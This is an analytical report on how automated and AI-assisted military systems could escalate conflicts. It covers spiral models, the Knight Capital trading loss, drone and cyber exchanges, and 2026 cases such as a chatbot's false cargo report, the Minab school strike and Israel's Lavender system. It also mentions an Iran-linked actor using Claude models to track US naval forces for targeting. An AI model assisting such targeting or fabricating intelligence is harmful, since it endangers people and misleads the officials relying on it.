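When the market opened, the eighth server began filling the same customer orders repeatedly. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 orders into 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. Before trading began, the firm's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them.

Senior staff saw the unwanted shares piling up soon after the market opened but couldn't tell where they came from. In one attempted fix, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This set off the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse. The firm had no clear rule for when to disconnect a faulty system.

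Knight's program would have kept trading whatever its rivals did, so its loss was not a spiral between opponents. The closest military equivalent is a single weapon or fleet that attacks the wrong targets until its ammunition is gone. But Knight's loss does show that people with 45 minutes and full authority to stop a machine can still fail to stop it, because they don't understand what it is doing and try to find the fault before switching it off.

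### How a spiral grows or dies out

A simple model separates the size of each response from its speed. Suppose two sides trade attacks, and each answers with 1.2 times the force it has just received. An exchange is one reply from each side, so it multiplies the force by 1.2 × 1.2, or 1.44. After ten exchanges, the force is about 38 times its original level.

| Each side's reply, compared with the attack it received | Change per exchange | Force after ten exchanges |
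|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 1.44 times | 38 times the first attack |
| Equal | None | The same as the first attack |
| 0.8 times | 0.64 times | About 1% of the first attack |

Ten exchanges take 100 seconds if each lasts ten seconds, and five days if each lasts 12 hours. The fight grows by the same amount per exchange in both cases, but in five days a president can telephone an opponent, discover that the first attack was a mistake, or order smaller replies. After 100 seconds, the people in charge may not yet know that anything has happened.

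A fight shrinks at any speed if each reply is smaller than the attack it answers. If each reply uses 0.8 times the force of the attack before it, the exchange fades away, and faster machines make it fade sooner. One side can also end a spiral alone. If A answers with 1.5 times the force it receives and B with 0.6 times, the force falls by a tenth with each round of replies. One slow side can also give both sides time, because a round cannot finish until both have replied. If A's software answers in five seconds but B's commanders take six hours, A's leaders have six hours to reconsider. This is one reason the danger is greatest when both sides have automated their replies, as Altmann and Sauer suppose.

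Automated replies can escalate a fight even if neither side wants them to. Suppose each side programs its system to reply exactly in kind, but the sensors count decoys and debris as weapons and overestimate every attack by 20%. Each side believes it is matching the other, but the force used grows by 44% each time both sides reply. Engineers who tested each system separately could find that it followed its instructions and miss the problem.

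The model leaves out thresholds, which matter a great deal in real conflicts. A small attack on a new kind of target, such as a capital city, can provoke more anger than a larger attack on a warship. Governments also don't set their replies by a fixed ratio. But the model still shows why we should ask of any pair of automated systems whether the replies grow and whether anyone can change them in time.

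### How far the comparison with markets holds

A spiral is harder to stop in war than in trading. Scharre stresses that nobody in a war can call "time out". An exchange could stop every buyer and seller of the E-mini at once, but a navy can stop only its own weapons, and it may lose ships if it pauses while the enemy keeps firing. On 6 May, shares kept falling when one exchange slowed trading and others did not, which shows how little a partial halt may achieve. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law wants a treaty to build automatic pauses into military AI, but it concedes that combat has no central authority to impose a pause.

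Markets can also undo some of the damage, but no one can reverse a missile strike that has killed a ship's crew. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. on 6 May, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level. WatersTechnology's *CME, Nextam* reported that Nasdaq and other exchanges then cancelled transactions.

Physical limits, however, restrain escalation. A trading program can send orders for as long as its owner stays connected, but a drone runs out of missiles. Suppose that each side has 200 missiles, the first attack uses one, and each reply is 1.2 times the last. Both sides would run out after about 12 rounds of attack and reply, having launched some 400 missiles in total. If each round took ten seconds, the fight would last about two minutes. Running out of missiles would limit the destruction, but it would not prevent a war, because both governments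 would then have to decide how to respond to the damage.

Weapons also take time to arrive. The table shows the shortest time two sides would need to complete ten exchanges if each fired back as soon as the other's weapons arrived. The speeds are round numbers for illustration.

| Weapon and distance | Time to arrive | Shortest time for ten exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Drone at 50 metres per second, 250 metres away | 5 seconds | 100 seconds |
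| Missile at 1 kilometre per second, 5 kilometres away | 5 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Missile at 1 kilometre per second, 100 kilometres away | 100 seconds | 33 minutes |
| Drone at 50 metres per second, 100 kilometres away | 33 minutes | 11 hours |

Distance therefore gives leaders time, unless a side replies as soon as it detects a launch. It might do so if it feared losing its weapons on the ground. Replies could then follow one another as fast as sensors and software allowed, with many missiles still in the air and perhaps nobody able to recall them.

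The strongest reason to doubt that a flash war would happen is that armed forces rarely let machines retaliate. Patriot and Aegis can fire automatically, but they fire at things that seem to be attacking. Shooting down a missile does almost no damage to the other side, so two purely defensive systems would not escalate a fight between them. A defensive system could still cause escalation by hitting an aircraft with people aboard, but a person would normally decide whether to retaliate.

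CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* made a broader version of this objection in 2018, arguing that common fears about autonomous weapons either went beyond what the technology could do or ignored the larger military process in which people use them. The technology has since advanced, so the point about process now matters more. Rules of engagement, planning and orders slow a fight down, but a government can change its orders within hours. Robert Work, the Pentagon official who foresaw fighting at machine speed, said in March 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal decisions to machines. He then conceded, in remarks quoted by Altmann and Sauer, that it might have to reconsider if a rival did so.

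### Where it could happen first

Drone swarms fit the theory best. Opposing swarms can operate a few hundred metres apart, their drones are too numerous for people to steer one by one, and jamming gives commanders a reason to let them act alone. The US military demonstrated a swarm of 103 small drones in 2016. Drones this small carry little explosive, so two swarms might destroy only each other in the first minutes of a fight. If they attacked nothing else, both governments could treat the incident as a loss of equipment. The danger is much greater if each swarm is also allowed to attack the ships or vehicles that launched the other.

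Scharre examines the decision to deploy autonomous weapons in the first place. A loitering munition circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. It cannot come back, so a commander who launches one has already decided to use force. A reusable drone can go on patrol before any fighting starts, and commanders might prefer it in a crisis because no pilot is at risk. If it can also fire without approval, Scharre argues, the commander may have handed it the decision to begin hostilities. It might attack a legitimate enemy target when nobody on its own side wanted a fight.

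Air defence at short range could also escalate a fight, even if neither side programmed its weapons to retaliate. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours and attack any radar it finds. Suppose one country sends several Harpies along a tense border. An air-defence battery detects one and automatically turns on a more powerful radar to track it. The signal attracts a Harpy, which destroys the radar. Neighbouring batteries detect the attack and switch on their radars, which attract more Harpies. Each system does what its designers intended, and the shooting spreads along the border until one side runs out of Harpies or radars, or someone orders the batteries to switch off.

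That example is invented, but people and machines have already produced a short version of it by accident. In 2003, an American fighter attacked a Patriot radar. According to Scharre, the radar had locked on to the aircraft, which a pilot has good reason to read as the start of an attack. The exchange ended after one shot because the two were on the same side and nobody fired back, but if they had been enemies, another battery might have.

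Several of the physical limits do not apply to automated responses to cyber attacks. An attack over a network arrives almost instantly, and a program does not run out of ammunition. Robert Work named cyber and electronic warfare as the areas where the United States would delegate decisions to machines, because they move faster than people can react. *Computer says, "war"?* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) lists automated responses to cyber attacks among the ways a state could in effect let a machine start a war, citing work by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks and others. It also lists volatile encounters between autonomous aircraft or underwater vehicles.

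The risk of escalation depends largely on what the automated response does. Blocking an intruder or disconnecting a network is defensive, like shooting down a missile, but attacking the computer the intrusion seems to come from is retaliation. Such an attack may hit the wrong country, because intruders often work through machines they have taken over elsewhere. If it damaged a hospital in a neutral state, it could widen a conflict without hitting the original attacker.

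Serious damage is harder to automate because an attack that shuts down a power grid usually depends on access that people have gained in advance. A program could therefore carry out only the attacks somebody had prepared. Most cyber attacks also do not kill anyone, so governments can respond with less force. For these reasons, a fast exchange of cyber attacks may end without consequences outside the networks. The exchange becomes much more dangerous if it disables a radar or a command system, because the officers who relied on that system may think an air attack is about to follow.

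### Has it ever happened?

Scharre, Altmann and Sauer, and Erskine and Miller document no case in which opposing military systems drove each other into a larger fight without human orders. Erskine and Miller, writing in January 2026, still treat it as a prospect. Altmann and Sauer's strongest real examples come from markets. One is an out-of-print biology textbook whose price on Amazon rose to $23.7 million in 2011 because two sellers' pricing programs kept reacting to each other. The rise took weeks and ended when one seller noticed. Even at that slow pace, the programs pushed the price out of control because their owners weren't watching.

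In the best-documented clashes involving drones, people ordered the escalation. The Forge describes one such clash on 10 February 2018, when an armed Iranian drone entered Israeli airspace from Syria. Israel shot it down and chose to bomb the base it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel struck Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. These four steps resemble the model's growing replies, but they left time for Russia to intervene, somewhat like a referee, after which the exchange stopped.

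In 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike and cancelled it less than an hour before it was due. The United States attacked Iranian radar and missile systems with cyber weapons instead. If an automatic rule had required immediate retaliation, Trump would have had no time to cancel the strike.

The absence of a known case is only weak reassurance, because opposing forces have so far rarely faced each other with weapons that could retaliate without orders. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law wants the Pentagon's AI office to simulate how such encounters might escalate. The simulations could show whether American systems tend to respond with more force than was used against them. They would be less reliable for predicting the whole exchange, because the Pentagon would have to guess how an opponent's secret software would respond.

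## What happened when AI supplied the intelligence in Gaza and Iran?

In spring 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an AI chatbot had wrongly identified its cargo as parts for nuclear weapons. Officials found the mistake just before the operation. On 28 February, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles had hit a girls' school in Minab after the military relied on outdated information about the site, which software seems to have passed on. In Gaza, Israeli officers said they had spent about 20 seconds approving each target picked by software, knowing that roughly one in ten was wrong. Commanders' decisions there about how much error and civilian death to accept probably mattered more than the software did.

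### The Chinese ship

The intelligence report about the ship caused immediate alarm when it circulated during the Iran war, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), the CNN story that revealed the incident on 18 September. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) sets out the steps. The last column of the table is an inference about what could have exposed the error.

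| Step | What happened | What could have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Question | An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, its list of cargo | A second analyst working on the same question |
| Answer | The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo as nuclear weapons components | Reading the manifest and the intercepts directly |
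| Report | The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the standard format | A note that a chatbot had identified the cargo |
| Circulation | The report spread within the military | A call to the analyst to ask for the evidence |
| Preparation | Aircraft took off and armed personnel got ready to board | A review of the evidence before anyone moved |
| Review | Officials examined the underlying intelligence, found the chatbot's mistake and stopped the operation | |

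If the boarding had gone ahead, it would have been ordered deliberately on the basis of a false report, like the admiral's strike in the invented frigate case. The boarding party would presumably have discovered the error when it inspected the cargo, but by then armed Americans would have controlled a Chinese ship.

### How reliable is the account?

CNN's story, excerpted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), relies on four anonymous sources who knew about the episode. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said that military planes were in the air. At least three people therefore described how far the operation got, but the public has no document to check their accounts against.

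Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, which senators later named in a letter as the source of the report, responded to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Their silence doesn't confirm the story, though they could easily have denied it if nothing of the kind had happened.

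Dozens of articles would add little to this evidence if they all repeated CNN. Retelling has also introduced mistakes. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says a special operations analyst found the error, but according to CNN, the analyst wrote the report and other officials found the error. It also places the incident in the days before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington on 24 September. CNN dated it to the spring, and only the news came out that week.

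Only one source claims that the report "almost started a war," and this is a judgment rather than something the source witnessed. China might have responded to a boarding with only a protest, or it might have gone further. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* judged that a boarding would have caused a serious diplomatic incident, and called the actual outcome a waste of resources.

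CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so it is hard to say what kind of mistake the chatbot made. It may have hallucinated the components, meaning it invented them, or it may have misinterpreted an ambiguous item on the manifest, such as industrial pumps or high-strength metal, that has uses in both ordinary industry and weapons programmes. A human analyst could have made the second mistake too. One source called the report "entirely false", which would fairly describe either mistake.

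### Why officers believed the report

The analyst probably showed the weak form of automation bias by accepting the chatbot's conclusion without checking it against the underlying intelligence. We can't be certain, because the evidence may have been too extensive or too technical for one person to check. In that case, whoever let analysts use a chatbot for such work would be partly at fault.

The officers who received the report seem not to have known at first that a chatbot had identified the cargo. It looked like a normal intelligence report written by a trained analyst. They were trusting a colleague, as the air-warfare officer on the Vincennes did, rather than knowingly trusting a machine too much. Training them to be wary of AI would not have helped unless the report had included a note that AI was involved.

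Using AI to format the report may also have mattered. According to Schuler, the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like an ordinary intelligence product. A badly written report might have made a reader wonder how the analyst had reached such a dramatic conclusion. Polish is some evidence that a human author took care, but a chatbot can give a false finding the same polish in seconds.

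The mixture of sources could also have misled readers. If neither the public information nor the intercepted communications mentioned nuclear components, and the chatbot supplied that link itself, the finding rests on the chatbot alone. But an officer who sees that the finding draws on both sources may think that two kinds of evidence independently support it.

Very few ships carry parts for nuclear weapons, so, as with the radar alarms, most reports of such parts could be false even if the chatbot rarely reported them on ships that had none. A report would be more likely to be true if analysts already had good reason to suspect the ship, but it would still make sense to ask for the original evidence before sending a boarding party.

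The Maritime Executive says that newer chatbot models are less likely to invent results. But the experiments on automation bias suggest that people check less when a system has usually been right, so the mistakes that remain may go further before anyone notices.

### What stopped the boarding

Officials stopped the operation by checking the intelligence behind the report, which shows that human review can work even late in the process. If commanders always examine the original evidence before boarding a foreign ship, the check worked as intended, although it came after aircraft had taken off. But if they checked only because one official happened to become suspicious, the next false report may get through.

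Time pressure doesn't seem to explain why the check came so late. A cargo ship at 15 knots covers about 360 nautical miles a day. If the ship was two days from port, staff had 48 hours to ask the analyst how the chatbot had reached its answer. A ship can be closer to port, or to waters where the United States would not board it, but staff usually have more time to check intelligence about a ship than about an approaching missile.

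According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the services had no common procedure for catching AI mistakes in target selection. Schuler adds that military and intelligence organisations use different systems with different safety procedures. An officer who receives a report from another command may not know what checks its author had to carry out.

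The number of users makes this more serious. Hegseth's strategy aims to give AI models to three million military and civilian staff at all classification levels. Suppose one in 100 of them asks one question about intelligence each day, and one answer in 1,000 contains a serious mistake. That would be 30 serious mistakes a day. Staff would probably notice or never use most of them, but a single mistake that a command missed at a bad moment could be enough to cause escalation.

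Iran's side also seems to have used AI to gather naval intelligence. Schuler reports that Anthropic stopped an actor linked to Iran from using its Claude models to track American naval forces and prepare material for targeting them. The data the actor collected included ship and aircraft transponder identifiers. An error in such data could lead an attacker to mistake a neutral ship for a warship, so checks on American analysts alone would not remove the danger.

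### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran, on the opening day of the war. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that most published estimates put the death toll between 150 and 175, including at least 123 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) puts the number of children killed at about 120. Some of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing child deaths with total deaths.

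The most detailed explanation comes from a Bloomberg investigation published in September. Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review blamed poor intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan, a partisan commentator, overstated this in the headline that the Pentagon blames AI. The Pentagon has not published the review, and AI was one of several causes the officials named.

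The school occupied a building that had once belonged to a military complex. Kalinin's *Провал разведки и технологий* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's findings, reports that the military used outdated data and satellite images together with the Maven Smart System. Someone may have classified the site correctly years ago and never updated the record after the building became a school. Old satellite images would then have seemed to confirm the old record without providing an independent check.

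A recent image might have shown that the building was no longer military. The military apparently also missed a written note identifying the site as a school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on Los Angeles Times reporting. Newsweek also mentions press reports, citing American officials, that warnings were ignored.

Whether this was automation bias depends on where the note was. If the people who approved the strike could have opened it with a click but relied on Maven's summary instead, they showed automation bias in its weak form. If the note sat in a separate database that Maven did not search, they may never have had a reasonable chance to find it. The error would then resemble the triage trap, because the software would have left out crucial information before anyone made a decision.

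### Was Maven at fault?

Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. This can be true even if Bloomberg's account is right, because software that accurately displays a record from several years ago hasn't malfunctioned. But it can make the record seem more trustworthy by putting it on a modern map next to fresh information, especially if the display doesn't show when someone last checked the record.

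The role of language models is even less clear. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time of the strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). A supplier that doesn't know whether its model helped to choose a target can't learn much from the mistake.

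Old data has caused similar mistakes without AI. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. In July, CIA director George Tenet told Congress that the databases used to check the target did not contain the embassy's current location, and that an officer who had doubts about the target had not managed to stop the strike. We therefore can't assume that the children in Minab would have survived if analysts had worked without Maven.

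Maven probably helped the military attack more than 1,000 targets on the first day. Even if only one record in 1,000 were out of date, that many strikes would hit about one site because of an outdated record. At 100 strikes a day, the same error rate would produce one such mistake every ten days, and people might discover the problem before the second.

The school could not move, so the attackers' own schedule determined how much time they had to check it. Erfan says the military relied on an AI system for work that had previously taken human analysts hours. But nobody has published how long staff spent on the site in Minab. They could have reviewed it for weeks before the war and still used the wrong images. More time would have prevented the strike only if someone had used it to get a new image or search for other records of the building.

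### Fewer people to check

Staff cuts may have removed some of the people most likely to do that. Erfan says the Pentagon had gutted its office for protecting civilians. Crow and Warren, two Democratic members of Congress, wrote to Hegseth about an inspector general's 13 May 2026 evaluation of the Pentagon's work on civilian harm, and pointed to staff who had left their positions across the department. The connection with Minab is plausible but unproven, since the Pentagon has not shown whether any of those people would have reviewed this target.

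The shortage of skilled staff started much earlier. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who oversaw Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades while the military focused on counterterrorism. He could hardly find people for such jobs even in 2017, according to The Decoder. He also thought a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

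These two views are in some tension. Commanders are responsible for checking targets, but without enough trained analysts they have to check fewer targets, check them less well or attack more slowly.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's use of AI in Gaza raised the same questions two years earlier, on a larger scale. The two best-known systems are the Gospel, which recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender, which identifies people as suspected militants. Most of what the public knows about how officers used them comes from reporting by the journalist Yuval Abraham and the magazine +972, working with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call.

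Abraham's *'A mass assassination factory'* (2023) describes how the Gospel helped Israel produce targets much faster. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that the army used to generate about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a new AI system had generated 100 in a day. A force that runs out of targets has a reason to pause an air campaign. The Gospel made running out less likely, although commanders still had to decide to attack.

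For *'Lavender'* (2024), Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system rated almost everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and at one point had marked as many as 37,000 people. In an early check of several hundred cases, it was right about 90% of the time. After that, the officers said, the army let staff treat its output almost as an order. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

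If a tenth of the 37,000 labels were wrong, the system marked about 3,700 people by mistake. Israel did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not the number of people it killed by mistake. The 90% figure is also uncertain because it depends on how officers defined a militant. Some of Abraham's sources said the system sometimes picked out police officers and civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants.

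The Israeli military denied that it used an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. In a response published by The Guardian in April 2024, it described the software as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The disagreement is partly about words, since a database that ranks people can reasonably be called either a tool for analysts or a system that identifies suspects. The more important dispute is whether analysts actually examined each target. The anonymous officers contradict the official statement on this, and outsiders can't check the records.

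### Commanders' thresholds

The Israeli officers said that the army had measured Lavender's error rate and decided to accept it. Even on their account, then, automation bias does not explain most of what happened. Teaching analysts to be more sceptical would not change the army's policy.

Commanders also set the minimum score at which the system marked someone as a target. An invented example shows how much this choice can matter. Every row uses the same software and scores but a different cut-off.

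| Score needed | Militants marked | Other people marked | Share of marks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 out of 100 | 12,000 | 600 | 5% |
| 80 out of 100 | 20,000 | 2,200 | 10% |
| 60 out of 100 | 24,000 | 9,000 | 27% |

A commander can get more targets by lowering the cut-off, but each reduction adds fewer militants and more people marked by mistake. Abraham's sources said that the number of people marked in Gaza changed as the army moved the cut-off, and that superiors pressed them for more targets. A general who sets a daily number of strikes puts the same kind of pressure on analysts.

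The limits on civilian deaths probably had a greater effect than Lavender's errors. The New York Times reported in *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters* (2024) that an order on 7 October 2023 allowed officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. Abraham's sources had also described limits of 15 or 20 for junior militants. The Israeli military acknowledged to the newspaper that it had changed its rules after the Hamas attack on 7 October, but said it had continued to follow the law.

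In 100 strikes under such a rule, an error rate of 10% would mean that ten were aimed at the wrong person. But a limit of 20 civilian deaths per strike would permit up to 2,000 even if the software identified every target correctly. Real strikes would often kill fewer civilians than the limit allows. Still, a government that wanted to reduce civilian deaths would prevent more of them by lowering the limit than by perfecting the software.

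### Sorting the causes

| Case | Wrong or old data | Automation bias | Time pressure | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship | A chatbot's false finding | Probable in the analyst, less so in later readers | No clear sign of it | No common procedure for checking AI output |
| Minab | The main cause, in Bloomberg's account | Possible, depending on whether staff could see the note | Plausible, and set by the attackers' schedule | Staff cuts and the scale of the first day's attack |
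| Lavender | Some people wrongly marked | Possible in 20-second approvals | Yes, from demands for more targets | The main cause, through thresholds and civilian limits |

The false report about the Chinese ship caused no deaths, but it is the most worrying of these cases for the danger of a wider war, because it was the only one that led directly toward conflict with another nuclear power. The deadly strikes in Minab and Gaza took place in wars that had already begun, against opponents without nuclear weapons. The ship case also involved the simplest technology. No weapon fired on its own, and the AI tool was a chatbot, which most staff would regard as less dangerous than a targeting system.

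The ship example also shows why rules that cover only weapons or targeting software can miss a serious risk. An analyst who asks about a cargo manifest may not think of the question as part of an attack, but it becomes part of one when a commander uses the answer to send armed people somewhere.

### The inquiries and the senators' letter

The Pentagon began investigating the Minab strike in March and interviewed service members who had taken part in it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. On 13 July, American lawmakers demanded the findings, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Three days later, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that the investigation had been with a military command for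 months. Three sources said leaders had held off on ordering the usual review of the intelligence behind the strike.

That review matters because interviews with the people who launched the missiles can't fully explain why the target was on their list. Investigators would also need to know who last updated the site's record, what Maven displayed and who had seen the note about the school. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

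The Straits Times reported in September that a UN mission had found grounds to believe that the United States committed war crimes in Iran and that Tehran committed crimes against humanity. A finding of legal responsibility would not by itself explain how the mistake in Minab got through the targeting process.

After CNN's report about the ship, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote to Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. They asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to investigate the ship incident and Minab, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). The senators relied on public reports for both incidents, so their letter is not independent evidence that the reports are correct.

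They argued that the Pentagon had put fast adoption of AI ahead of effective control. They criticised the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's 2024 directive on AI in national security, and objected to a Pentagon strategy that treats governance requirements as obstacles. They also wanted standards strict enough that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors", particularly when the product might lead to action against a nuclear-armed opponent. No standard can guarantee error-free work from AI or from human analysts, but the Pentagon could require every report to identify claims that came from AI.

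The senators also accused the Pentagon of harassing an AI company that did not want its products used in fully autonomous attacks. They did not name the company, but the description fits Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over such uses, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

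IANS reported no reply from Hegseth or Clayton. In their broadest request, the senators asked investigators to find out whether other serious failures in AI-enabled targeting had gone undisclosed. CNN's sources had already said that errors like the one about the ship had happened before, but the public still doesn't know how many or whether officials caught them all in time.

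## When does a mistaken attack lead the other side to escalate?

Mistaken attacks have rarely led the victim to start or widen a war. In most of the exceptions, the victim's leaders were already at war or preparing for one. But past victims usually had days or weeks to decide how to respond, and they might have less time in a faster war. Escalation is also more likely if the mistake kills people or if the victim was already expecting an attack.

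### Why accidents look deliberate

The victims of an attack can see the damage but not the mistake that caused it. After the frigate in the strait shot down the neutral patrol plane, the neighbour's government had wreckage, eleven deaths and a radar recording of a missile, the same evidence a deliberate attack would have left. It could not see the wrong label on the frigate's screen that explained the launch.

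Evolution has inclined people to see intention where there is none, according to a Just Security article on AI and signalling between states. Armed forces also work hard to prevent unauthorised fire, so a foreign government will naturally assume that someone ordered the launch. The political scientist Robert Jervis observed that governments tend to see their rivals as more united and better coordinated than they are. They know about the confusion in their own ministries but see only what other governments end up doing.

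A government that privately accepts an attack was a mistake may still feel it has to retaliate. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, describes several sources of this pressure. Voters may demand a response, and officials may fear that their country will look weak in the next crisis if it does nothing. Anger also makes people more willing to take risks.

Believing that the attack was a mistake could even give the victim a reason to strike. An air-defense battery that has mistaken one airliner for a missile may do it again, and the victim can't fix another country's software. If the attacker refuses to switch the system off, the victim may see destroying it as the safest choice.

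The explanation also has to reach someone who will listen. After the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Clinton apologised in public, but President Jiang Zemin did not take his call for a week. In a war, jamming or a cyber attack could cut communications altogether. NDU Press (2023) warns that the United States and China still don't understand each other's deterrent signals well, and sees a high risk that a misunderstanding will inadvertently escalate into a major conflict.

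### Would anyone believe that a machine was to blame?

A government that attacked on purpose can blame its software as easily as one whose software really failed, so the claim alone is weak evidence of an accident. Suppose the victim thinks there is a 30% chance that an attack was an accident, and expects an attacker to blame a machine after 95% of accidents and 80% of deliberate attacks. Hearing that excuse should raise its estimate to only about 34%.

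An offer to let foreign investigators examine the system's records would be more convincing. If attackers would make that offer after 60% of accidents but only 5% of deliberate attacks, it should raise the other side's estimate of the probability that the attack was an accident from 30% to about 84%. Armed forces have a good reason not to make the offer, because an enemy could learn from the records how to fool the system.

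Human approval probably makes it harder to believe that a machine error caused a strike. If an officer approved the strike, the victim can fairly reply that a person decided to attack. A rule meant to keep people in control could therefore make a real machine error look more like government policy.

A state may retaliate even if it believes the attack was an accident. *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) describes survey experiments with American national security experts. The experts thought an accident in which a rival's AI-enabled weapon killed American troops deserved retaliation more than an accident involving only human operators. Just Security suggests that the experts may want to "punish the rival for delegating lethal decision-making to a machine". That position is coherent, because the rival chose to use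 the weapon even if the malfunction was an accident. However, the experts were all American and were responding to a hypothetical case.

Findings on civilian accidents are less consistent. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people gave an AI system an average blame score of 78 and its human user 45. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, found that people generally blamed AI agents about as much as human ones. According to *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), people blame autonomous systems more than systems that rely on human input, but most research finds that they blame AI less than they blame people.

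These civilian results don't settle how a victim would treat a foreign government. A person can blame the machine and be just as angry with whoever deployed it. Erskine and Miller worry that political and military leaders will treat AI as responsible for its actions and so let themselves "off the moral hook". A victim who suspected this would probably be less willing to accept an apology.

### Why most mistakes don't widen a war

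Soldiers misidentify targets in every war, and sceptics can point to many serious errors that did not lead to another war. In each case below, the attackers hit something they had not meant to hit and killed people from another country.

| Mistaken attack | Deaths | How the victim's side saw it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet fighter shoots down a Korean airliner, 1983 | 269 | President Reagan called it a massacre | Condemnation and restrictions on the Soviet airline |
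| Iraqi jet hits the USS Stark, 1987 | 37 | Washington accepted that it was a mistake | No American attack on Iraq |
| American aircraft bombs China's embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | 3 | Beijing rejected the American explanation | Protests and a break in military contacts |
| Iran shoots down a Ukrainian airliner, 2020 | 176 | Ukraine demanded a full account | Claims for compensation |

Governments restrained themselves whether or not they believed the explanation. The United States was leaning towards Iraq in its war with Iran when Iraq hit the Stark, so it had little to gain from fighting Iraq. China was much less receptive to the American explanation for the bombing of its Belgrade embassy, but it did not want to go to war over Yugoslavia.

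The table leaves out mistakes that did contribute to escalation, such as the German bombs on London in 1940 and the false reports from the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964. But Britain and Germany were already at war, and President Johnson's officials had drafted a resolution authorising force in Southeast Asia before the Tonkin incident. A sceptic would say these mistakes affected the timing of decisions leaders were already inclined to make.

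A mistaken attack could also convince the victim that a larger one is coming, which might tempt it to strike first. Such pre-emptive wars are rare. In a 1995 article, *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, the political scientist Dan Reiter examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and counted only three as pre-emptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Six-Day War of 1967.

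Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* explains this by arguing that the advantage of striking first rarely exceeds the losses from fighting. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100 points to each. Each would win a war half the time, and each would lose 20 points by fighting. War is therefore worth 30 points to each (50 − 20), and both should prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that.

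If striking first raises a country's chance of winning to 60%, attacking is worth 40 points, so both countries still do better by splitting the 100 points evenly. Peace becomes impossible only if striking first raises that chance above 70%, because each country would then need more than 50 points to choose peace over attacking. Few real attackers can expect so large an advantage.

But a mistaken attack can change how leaders weigh the damage from a war. Suppose anger over the deaths leads both governments to count that damage as 5 points instead of 20, though the actual damage and the military balance are unchanged. If whoever strikes first has a 60% chance of winning, each government now needs 55 points to stay at peace, and no division can give both that much.

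The historian Marc Trachtenberg argued in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* that Europe's leaders understood that mobilising their armies would probably bring war, and that they had not lost control of events to military timetables. If he is right, the most famous example of a war that supposedly ran out of control is a poor model for a war that machines start and leaders cannot stop.

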